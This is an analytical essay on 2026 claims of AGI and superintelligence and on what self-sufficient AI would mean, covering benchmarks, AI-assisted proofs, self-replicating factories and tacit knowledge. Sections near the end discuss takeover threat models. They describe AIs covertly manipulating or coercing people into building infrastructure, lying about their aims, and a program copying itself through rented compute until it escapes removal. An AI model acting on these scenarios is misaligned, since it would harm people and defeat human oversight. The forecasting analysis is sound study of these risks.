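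Both scores are genuine, and a claim about Astra as OpenAI runs it can reasonably use the higher one, but the 37-point gap is too large to omit when quoting either. OpenAI's published figures also changed. A draft that news organisations saw before the launch gave 98.6% instead of 99.9%, and OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the organisation had tested and a meaningful step forward, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC-AGI-3's games are closed and deterministic. Unlike in a kitchen or an office, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and nothing from outside interferes.

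### How broad the evidence is

A claim of general intelligence needs breadth as well as one excellent score, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's. OpenAI reported good results on several modern benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects.

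Much of the rest of the comparison has less evidence behind it. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. The Society also lists established tests of robots and self-driving cars, and says that researchers have not directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. Missing results can't support a claim of generality, though they don't count as failures.

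Astra also did less well in independent tests than in OpenAI's own. According to Live Science, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It did worse than Sol in tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, which suggests that a model can improve greatly at unfamiliar puzzles while getting slightly worse at other tasks. Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, and on the new version Astra shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1.

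Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would be fairly weak evidence against Astra's intelligence, because some brilliant adults also can't do things that an eight-year-old can, such as recognise faces. His better objection is that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, roughly the ability to adapt efficiently to something new, and that no single test is likely to cover all the others.

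Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney went further. She said that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. If that is her reason, she can say that Brockman's claim is unsupported, but not that it is false.

The best argument for Brockman's claim is that one model, Astra, did very well at mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, which have little in common. That is probably enough to count as AGI under a modest definition, such as Chen and colleagues', but it isn't enough under OpenAI's charter, because Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench and nobody published a comparison with workers across most of the economy.

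### The Navier–Stokes proof

Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and this looked like better evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

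But the proof came from a more capable model than Astra, so the AGI Society didn't credit Astra with the discovery. The proof therefore doesn't support Huang's claim that AGI had arrived with Astra's release. Brockman's vaguer phrase, "the AGI era", could cover any model that OpenAI had at the time.

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one of the prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI announced the solution about a week later. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for a year, and a bitter argument over credit followed. On 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. It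 got little attention because Alpöge had announced something bigger the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any limit. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never gets much larger than the square root of the limit, which for a million is 1,000.

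In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied what is now known as the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and conjectured that, apart from one well-understood set, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians failed to prove this for 167 years, though nearly all of them were convinced it was true, and many published theorems assume it.

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The Hindustan Times points out that the kernel is a completely different kind of software from Claude. It is a conventional program that applies rules literally and uses no statistics, so the check does not rely on one language model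 approving another's work.

### What the computer checks establish

A proof that passes a computer check can still mislead. The code might prove an easier statement under the same name, rely on a hidden assumption or exploit a bug in the kernel. It could even contain malicious code that interferes with the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after Alpöge's announcement and dealt with most of these possibilities. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

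Number theorists had already reviewed the library's wording of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute anything, to rule out interference. They declared "full confidence" in the result.

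Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and looked for hidden assumptions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The results include a wider version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

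An error is therefore very unlikely, because it would have to go undetected by several checkers that share little code, or be in the statement that specialists had vetted. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99% even before the volunteers had finished.

The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't show why. Only one of the original files contained any comments for a human reader, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code under their direction, and that version also passed Rubinstein's checks. But according to its documentation, no mathematician had read it through.

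Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove, referring readers to the Lean code instead. The Clay Institute won't award its prize until the proof has been published in an eligible form, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

Several newspapers repeated Alpöge's incorrect statement that the proof in words came to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking and apologised. The joke has no bearing on whether the Lean proof is valid, but the only account of how he and Claude found the proof also comes from him.

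### How much of the proof was Claude's

In a note quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits himself with the beginning of the work and Claude with the end. He had Claude combining two ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work to a similar setting where the real problem could be attacked. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

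Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. In the 1960s and 70s, the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed a way to prove an easier analogue of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. His method uses an expression that equals zero many times at the same point, as (x − 3)⁵ does at x = 3. Mathematicians find these repeated zeros by differentiating, as in school calculus, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. A calculation that runs up to a number X would need about √X lifts, or about a thousand if X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

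Claude and Alpöge also had help from earlier work by OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about Stepanov's method, to 16 November. OpenAI also announced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" on 6 October. This statement is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, but proving it had itself been a long-standing goal. Jonathan Keating of Oxford still called the November proof a "very big leap forward" in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

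In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but had found a new partial result. Alpöge had wanted to solve it since childhood and expected to need decades. Together they did something that neither had managed separately, and Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Claude's earlier failure suggests that Alpöge mattered, although the comparison is rough because OpenAI's October results came in between and the model may have improved.

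Nobody outside Anthropic can say much more, since Alpöge hasn't released his prompts or disclosed how much computing power he used. He might have supplied two decisive ideas or two hundred corrections. He admits that he published before he had mastered the mathematics around the proof, which Brian Conrad of Stanford called "frankly completely outrageous". Conrad may be right that this was bad scientific manners, but the admission is important evidence about Claude, because Alpöge can't have supplied the parts of the argument that he doesn't understand.

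### Whether it was superintelligence

Musk wrote on 22 November that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." According to El Cronista (2026), he was replying to a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree that a 19th-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. Musk didn't say which model he meant, and he offered no evidence besides the proof.

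Others made his case more carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In 2024, for example, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later helped to check the proof, said that an AI that could prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Naming the problem in advance matters because a company that tries a thousand famous problems will solve the ones that happen to suit its model, and outsiders may mistake those for the hardest.

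It also came much earlier than expected. Days before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and in October Terence Tao, perhaps the world's best-known mathematician, had suggested 2050. One response is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, another long-standing critic of AI development, that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much better ways to build AI may be too. Häggström adds that mathematics, programming and AI research use similar skills, so he expects a system that excels at the first two to be good at the third.

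Understanding AI considers that view and then an alternative, that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model might settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A plausible reason is that a model can use Lean to check a proof within hours, so it can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one, while a wedding planner gets one attempt and the couple may not say what went wrong.

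Yudkowsky would accept much of that. He claims only that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but he thinks this includes improving AI. So the disagreement is mostly about how many important activities can be tested quickly and cheaply. Unlike a foreign policy or a friendship, a new training method is fairly easy to test if one has enough chips. On this evidence, rapid progress in AI research seems more likely than it did in October, and progress in everything else depends on whether better AI researchers can work around the lack of tests.

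On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach from Claude's. Masullo worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He says it is unfit for submission, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible and sees no major gaps. If the proof is correct, it would show that a person can prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Claude's proof would then still be evidence of its enormous speed, but much weaker evidence that it can do work that no person could do in practice.

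LeCun's sarcastic reply to Musk contained a real argument. He observed that developers have "billions of hours of training data" for driving and still cannot match what a teenager learns in 20 hours of practice. He concluded, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence." LeCun was applying Chollet's criterion, efficiency in learning, to an ordinary physical skill, whereas Musk was judging by the most difficult thing a machine had done.

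NDTV quoted some of the people who objected on X. One noted that the 17-year-old had "17 years of training", which is fair, since a teenager already understands roads, pedestrians and bad weather before driving for the first time. Another said that self-driving cars are already superhuman and carry paying passengers. Waymo has published comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. But LeCun was talking about driving in all conditions, and a car that drives more safely than people only in the cities where it operates hasn't yet met that standard.

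Neither man's evidence settles the matter under Bostrom's definition, which allows a few failures and requires more than a proof in one field. Some of the credit for the proof also belongs to Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, so "unequivocal" was the wrong word. Musk's claim would need comparable results from the same system, without an expert to steer it, in fields such as medicine, law, business and history, where no proof checker can verify the answers.

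### Breadth against proof

Chen and colleagues made a broad claim and supported it with an argument about standards. Experiments can't refute a standard, but readers can apply it to people and older machines and judge whether the results are reasonable. The September claims rest on test scores. Outsiders can rerun some of the tests, as ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis did, but many of the scores come from the company that was selling the model. The Riemann proof is by far the narrowest of the three achievements. It is also by far the best verified, because anybody with a large enough computer can check it without trusting Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude.

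Proving a single theorem doesn't establish general ability, however well the proof is checked. Benchmark scores, however many, can show that a system surpasses the best people only if those people took the same tests. Chen and colleagues' conclusion seems defensible on their own undemanding definition. The claim that AGI has arrived is true on some definitions but false on OpenAI's own. On the evidence of November 2026, a first-rate mathematician working with Claude was ahead of any mathematician working alone, at least in speed, which still falls far short of what Musk claimed.

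## What it means for an AI to be self-sufficient

Claude's reliance on people to keep its data centres running doesn't count against it under most definitions of intelligence. Two recent definitions take this reliance into account by using a hypothetical in which all people are gone.

In December 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, posted a definition of AGI on X. According to the news site Coinlive, he defined it as an AI that, given robot bodies, could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people feel between AGI and the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly relies on human input.

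Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after all humans suddenly died.

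The main difference is that Buterin's definition assumes the AI is given robot bodies, while Cotra's requires the machines to be in place already. Cotra's therefore depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI could do every job in a power station by controlling robots, but power companies still employed people and owned hardly any robots. If everyone vanished, the AI would pass Buterin's test because it would be given the robots it needed. It would probably fail Cotra's because the stations would break down before it could build enough robots, though she allows that it might find a creative solution.

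Buterin's definition also doesn't specify how many robots the AI would have. An AI with a billion robots and a warehouse of spares might have decades to learn how to make more, while one with fifty might never restart a chip factory, however intelligent it was.

The definitions also differ in what has to survive. Civilisation could include courts and orchestras, whereas Cotra requires only more AI. Because her definition applies to a population, a collection of narrow systems might meet it if together they could do everything required, even if none of them was general.

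Cotra regards the dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects the AI industry to put new abilities to use quickly, so she thinks the gap between the two definitions should be short. She says that anyone who expects a long gap disagrees with her in an important way about the future of AI.

### Five degrees of self-sufficiency

People who call an AI "self-sustaining" may mean anything from paying its own bills to running a mine. It helps to separate five degrees:

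| Degree | What the AI manages without help | What would still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying its running costs | Earns enough to rent computers | Losing its customers or suppliers |
| Staying switched on | Keeps power, cooling and networks running | The first serious breakdown |
| Repairing its hardware | Finds faults and fits spare parts | Running out of spares |
| Replacing its hardware | Makes new chips, robots and power equipment as old ones wear out | A shortage or change it can't adapt to |
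| Growing | Builds more than it loses | Physical limits |

Paying running costs differs from the other four because money is a claim on other people's work and would be worthless if there were no people. A fully self-sufficient population would not need to earn anything. An AI might also earn millions while being unable to do a physical task as simple as tightening a screw.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who were planning an automated factory on the Moon, defined repair as anything a machine does to itself without increasing its numbers, mass or complexity, including replacing worn-out components. For AI, it makes more sense to separate installing a component from making one. A technician can swap a chip in minutes, but making that chip requires a factory, which needs spare parts of its own.

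An AI population grows only if it builds more than it loses. Suppose it has 1,000 robots that last five years on average, so about 200 wear out each year. If it builds 150 in a year, it will end the year with about 950. Building 200 would keep the number level, and building 300 would raise it by 10%.

Cotra expects such a population to grow at first by improving software, for instance by compressing models so more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. As it grew, it would need to find new materials when the old ones became scarce, cope with its own heat and pollution, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms. She concludes that it would have to discover new science.

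Growth is a demanding requirement for what she calls a minimal threshold. A population that merely replaced itself for a thousand years would seem self-sufficient to most people, but it wouldn't meet her definition because it wouldn't be growing.

### How many people it would still need

Full self-sufficiency would come late, so Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, which she thinks may be more relevant to policy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss how many people an AI population would still need and whether those people would have to be skilled. In Cotra's example, a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras do the remaining physical work, and the AI directs them through earpieces.

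Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do all the work, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He points out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

Cotra explained that she meant a few thousand people alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought that was too few, because the tasks left for people are scattered across many sites. Even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Suppose 20,000 mines, power stations and factories each need one person on hand at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes about four people working 40 hours each, or more than 80,000 people in total, even if each of them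 is idle most of the day. Travelling crews could reduce that number, but only where a breakdown can wait for them to arrive.

The skill of the people an AI depends on matters as much as their number. If it needs 10,000 specialists who each understand a particular machine, they can refuse to work and would take years to replace, whereas almost any adult could replace a worker who only follows instructions. Cotra guesses that an AI would need tens of millions of people today. She worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people acting under coercion or willingly taking the AI's side could be enough to sustain it.

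In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measured dependence by output instead of headcount. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Buterin defines superintelligence similarly, as the point when people no longer add to productivity. Both compare it to chess, where a person can no longer help a good program.

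Farming has not yet reached adequacy. Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without people. Adequacy would not guarantee self-sufficiency. If the population of 1,000 robots could build ten new ones a year unaided, it would have reached adequacy but would still be shrinking. Supremacy in producing AI would be far more than self-sufficiency requires.

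### Von Neumann's machine and its spare parts

Engineers have a more exact way to describe what a self-sufficient system has to supply, drawn from research on machines that build copies of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann began this research in the 1940s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes one of his designs.

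The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part and throws it back if it isn't the one it needs. Once it has the right part, it searches for the next and joins the two. It continues until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's tape only has to describe the rest of the self-copying machine. The machine can copy the tape without a description of it, much as a photocopier can copy a page regardless of what is written on it. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

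The design doesn't explain where the parts come from. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could also be said to reproduce, but only because somebody else had built nearly all of the new one. Real factories have the same problem. Freitas and Zachary mention a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in November 1980, in which robots would make robots with only 100 supervisors. It would presumably still have relied on other companies for steel and electronics.

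### Closure of matter, energy and information

The NASA study included a design for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would dig up lunar soil, extract materials from it and build more of itself. Its designers called the question of whether the factory could make all of its own parts the problem of closure. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that a self-reproducing system supplies itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) still treats the problem as fundamental to designing such systems.

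Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can handle and shape materials in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. It has information closure if it can control the whole process. The lunar factory would lack information closure if people on Earth had to steer its robots, even if it could make every part and generate all its own power. In Cotra's example of people with earpieces, the AI supplies most of the information and people handle some of the materials.

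A system can have full closure and still take in outside materials and energy, as long as it can collect and process them itself. A lunar factory, for example, would take in sunlight and soil, just as a plant does.

The factory must also be able to make each kind of part as fast as it needs new ones. If it needs 100 new bearings a year and can make only ten, it will eventually run out and stop.

Adding a machine to fill one gap can create others, because the new machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that this process ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. Otherwise, the list of parts never ends and a factory can't achieve closure. Suppose the factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and each requires half a new kind on average. The first round adds 500 kinds, the next 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If the average is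 0.9, the total approaches 10,000.

The world economy shows that the list of machines needed to make other machines does end, since people and machines together already make all of them. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a kind of self-replicating organism made up of humans and machines. But nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

### How far imported parts go

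Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for some purposes. The remaining 4 to 10% would be "vitamin parts" shipped from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Even at those percentages, growth depends on imports. If closure by mass is c, every tonne of new machinery contains 1 − c tonnes of imported parts, so one tonne of imports is enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of machinery. That is 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%. Once that machinery is built, growth stops until more imports arrive.

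Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 99% closure, so 1% of the mass of its new machinery must be imported. It doubles in size every year and starts with seven tonnes of imported parts. It uses one tonne in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. After three years it weighs 800 tonnes and has no imported parts left, and doubling again would take another eight tonnes. Building faster would use up the parts sooner without letting the factory grow any larger. With 99.9% closure, the same seven tonnes would support 7,000 tonnes of new machinery, or about six doublings.

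Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the store contains the right mix of parts and that nothing wears out. A factory that needs chips can't use spare ball bearings instead. When imported parts fail and the system can't make or salvage replacements, it will begin to shrink.

The last few percent of a factory's materials are also the hardest to obtain. The NASA team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get all its chemical elements. A mix of 84 elements similar to the one American industry uses would take nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, mostly because some elements are so rare. A simpler design with 18 elements would take 45 kilograms. But both designs, and a third with 28 elements, could get more than 90% of their material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team concluded that importing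 the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper, and that a factory without imports should use as few rare elements as possible.

The space planners expected to import parts such as microelectronics, which would be a particular problem for an AI population because everything else it built would exist to support its chips. Chips are a tiny share of the total weight, so they might be only a minor import for a lunar factory with 99% closure by mass. A high percentage by mass is therefore a poor guide to how long AI could survive without people.

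Counting parts instead of weighing them causes a different problem, because the total depends on what is treated as a part. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that a modern jet has more than 200,000 unique parts, but a tiny device that assembled itself from atoms could be said to have only 92, one for each natural element. Anyone claiming 99% closure therefore needs to state what they counted and what the system was allowed to take from its surroundings.

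### A bacterium, a castaway, a country and a program

Some bacteria can live on little more than water, sugar and mineral salts. They use these to make every part of themselves, including the machinery that makes the parts, and then divide. They have closure of matter, energy and information, and would hardly be affected if people disappeared. Other bacteria can grow only inside a host that supplies substances they can't make. Closure depends on the surroundings, so a bacterium that is self-sufficient in a pond may be unable to sustain itself in distilled water.

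A person alone on an island is not self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. She can stay alive by finding food, and her body can heal its cuts. But she can't replace herself when she grows old, and if she arrived with a steel axe, she probably can't make another. A large enough group of people could do both. Self-sufficiency in this sense is therefore a property of populations, and we learn little about a person from her failure to achieve it alone.

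A country cut off from trade has farms, power stations and many skilled workers, but may lack some medicines and machine parts. It can live on its stocks at first and later change what it needs, as European countries did in the Second World War when they ran cars on gas from burning wood. People can survive with much older technology, because their bodies need food and warmth but not factories. An AI population might be able to use older, simpler chips and think more slowly, but it would still need chips.

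A program that earns money to rent computers meets only the first of the five degrees. Suppose it makes $3,000 a month from freelance programming and spends $2,000 on computing. It can save the difference until it has enough to start a copy of itself, and the copies can do the same. This process resembles reproduction, but it depends on people for hardware, electricity and customers. If people vanished, the program would last only until the power failed. Even without being self-sufficient, it could be hard to get rid of, because its owners might not know where all the copies were, and that is a reason to worry about losing control of it.

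### Self-sufficiency as a test of intelligence

Buterin was defining general intelligence, but self-sufficiency and intelligence don't imply each other. Bacteria and dandelions are self-sufficient without being intelligent, while a mathematician is intelligent but depends on thousands of strangers. If relying on other people for food doesn't make the mathematician's theorem less impressive, relying on them to cool its chips doesn't make a theorem proved by Claude less impressive either.

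Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, also argues that an AI's ability to maintain itself in the physical world is fundamentally different from its intellectual ability. He lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive without people. Some relate to intelligence, such as learning from unlabelled data, but others mostly don't, such as a supply of spare parts and protection from weather and animals. He compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what is strictly necessary.

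Buterin's test partly answers the objection that even a bacterium is self-sufficient, since no bacterium could carry on a civilisation. To pass, an AI would have to run a vast number of different processes and deal with whatever went wrong. Passing would be strong evidence of broad ability, probably better than any benchmark score, because nobody could have prepared the AI for every failure.

The evidence would be weaker if the AI survived for only a year or two. Engineers might have automated every routine task in advance, and then much of the intelligence would be theirs, as when somebody types a winning strategy into a card-playing program. Surviving "indefinitely," as Cotra puts it, would make this explanation less plausible, because sooner or later a mine runs out or a storm destroys something the engineers expected to last.

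Failing the test would prove much less than passing it. If somebody copied one brilliant mathematician's mind into a million robot bodies and everyone else vanished, none of the copies would know how to run a chip factory. They would have to learn from books while the existing machines wore out. They might fail, but they would still be intelligent. Self-sufficiency is therefore a reasonable way to show that an AI civilisation is broadly capable, but a bad requirement for calling a machine as smart as a person.

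### Why Cotra forecasts it anyway

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and self-sufficiency matters to one version of that risk whether or not it measures intelligence. An AI that still needed people would harm itself by killing them all, so a system that planned to outlive people would first have to become self-sufficient, or be confident that it soon could.

Cotra expects that if a model tried to take over this year, it would try to become less dependent on people, so researchers could watch for signs of that.

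Her other reason is that the milestone reveals disagreements that phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" can hide. It is hard to be vague about whether machines would still be mining quartz and building power stations a century after the last person died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that a self-sufficient population will exist within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI has already arrived would find that prediction absurd.

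It may still be hard to tell when AI has become self-sufficient, because nobody will test this by removing every person. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. To reduce the uncertainty, she wants researchers to map the whole AI production stack and track how many people it needs.

She also warns against waiting for full self-sufficiency before taking precautions. AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure the systems lack, perhaps in secret. They might even take and keep control of the world while people still do the essential physical work.

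## The argument that a highly competent system could look after itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky once put much of the case for self-sufficient AI into a question. If an agent were clever enough to design its own biology, he asked in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in what sense would it still depend on the human economy? Applied to the AI production stack, which is everything needed to make and run AI, the argument has four premises:

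1. The system can solve any problem that people can solve.
2. Keeping the production stack going consists of such problems.
3. The system would have the bodies, materials and access to act on its solutions.
4. It could do so before the existing equipment fails.

So it could sustain itself.

Ajeya Cotra expects all of this to become true, more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee mostly doubts premise 3, because he thinks good, durable robots are a long way off, but he also doubts that the AI would know enough. The writer Kevin Kelly and François Chollet object to premise 1 if it takes solving a problem to mean thinking about it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the part of premise 3 that infers control from ability. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, since people already keep the stack going.

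### Any problem, and all of them at once

Premise 1 requires more than most definitions of AGI do. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, and the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out motor skills and professional know-how. Suppose the stack depends on 5,000 skills and an AI has 99% of them. It still lacks 50, and if one of those is replacing a seal in the pump that supplies a chip factory with pure water, the factory stops. The AI might learn the skill or work around it, but an announcement that AGI has arrived would not show that it could.

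Premise 2 is true only of people as a group, since no one person can make a modern chip from sand and ore. The AI therefore has to match the combined skills of many trades.

An AI that can solve any problem may also be unable to solve all of them at once. Suppose it has 20 robots, each of which can repair any fault in a day. If 500 faults occur in a week, the robots will repair 140. Software is easy to copy, but each running copy needs chips and each repair needs a robot, so the AI could be competent at every task and still fall behind.

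### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that workers have but no one has written down, such as a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and the rest of humanity tries to restart the factories. He thinks this could well take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular problem.

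The people left in this example are generally intelligent, have hands and can walk into the factories. If they would still need decades, then general intelligence and capable bodies don't guarantee a quick restart. But nobody has tried it, and Lee says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, agrees with Lee that much of the knowledge behind advanced chips is in engineers' minds and is passed on through apprenticeship. It adds that robots with hands as good as ours would not automatically have these skills, since most people take years to learn a trade.

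One well-documented case from another field is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. About a decade later, when the government needed more, few records remained and nearly all the experienced staff had left, according to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Engineers tried to recreate the old process, but their material wasn't right. They eventually discovered that the product needed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients, which modern cleaning methods were removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

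Interviewing those workers would not have solved the problem, because nobody knew the crucial fact. This makes tacit knowledge look like an even greater obstacle than Lee suggests. But the new engineers solved the problem within several years by investigating it. The rest of American industry supplied them during that time, though, and an AI without people would not have that support.

A second case concerns a gas laser that a Canadian laboratory announced around 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins followed British physicists who were trying to build their own. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one, and even that contact did not guarantee success.

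Cotra replies to Lee that companies will train AI on these tasks while the workers are still there, because it is profitable to automate what a Taiwanese technician does. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that gaps in its training won't matter much. Faced with an unfamiliar task, it would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wondered whether the first reply gets the incentives right, since replacing a factory's staff would save their wages but might not make the factory run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, is not expanding fast enough for its AI customers. That is persuasive for chip factories, but Clara Collier, who was interviewing them, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to automate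 the many suppliers further up the chain. A firm where twelve people make one kind of valve is unlikely to justify an expensive training programme. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together from one very broad course of training.

Her two replies are stronger together. The more skills an AI has already practised, the fewer it has to work out in an emergency. It also has an advantage over any apprentice, because once one copy has learned to set up a machine, developers can give the skill to all the others. Training would not capture a fact like the Fogbank impurity, though. An AI that copied the old process exactly would get the right result without knowing why, and would fail when a supplier sent purer ingredients.

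AI Impacts draws a more reassuring conclusion from this. An AI that planned to outlive people would have to test its skills first or risk its future on untested ones, and people would probably notice the tests, since it is much easier to see that an AI is running a chip factory than to tell whether it is lying about its aims. One reader objected that the piece never really tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses some obvious ways to make it easier. Another difficulty is that, if Cotra is right, companies will run these tests themselves, openly and for profit, so nobody will have a reason to be alarmed when the AI passes.

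### Thinking and experiment

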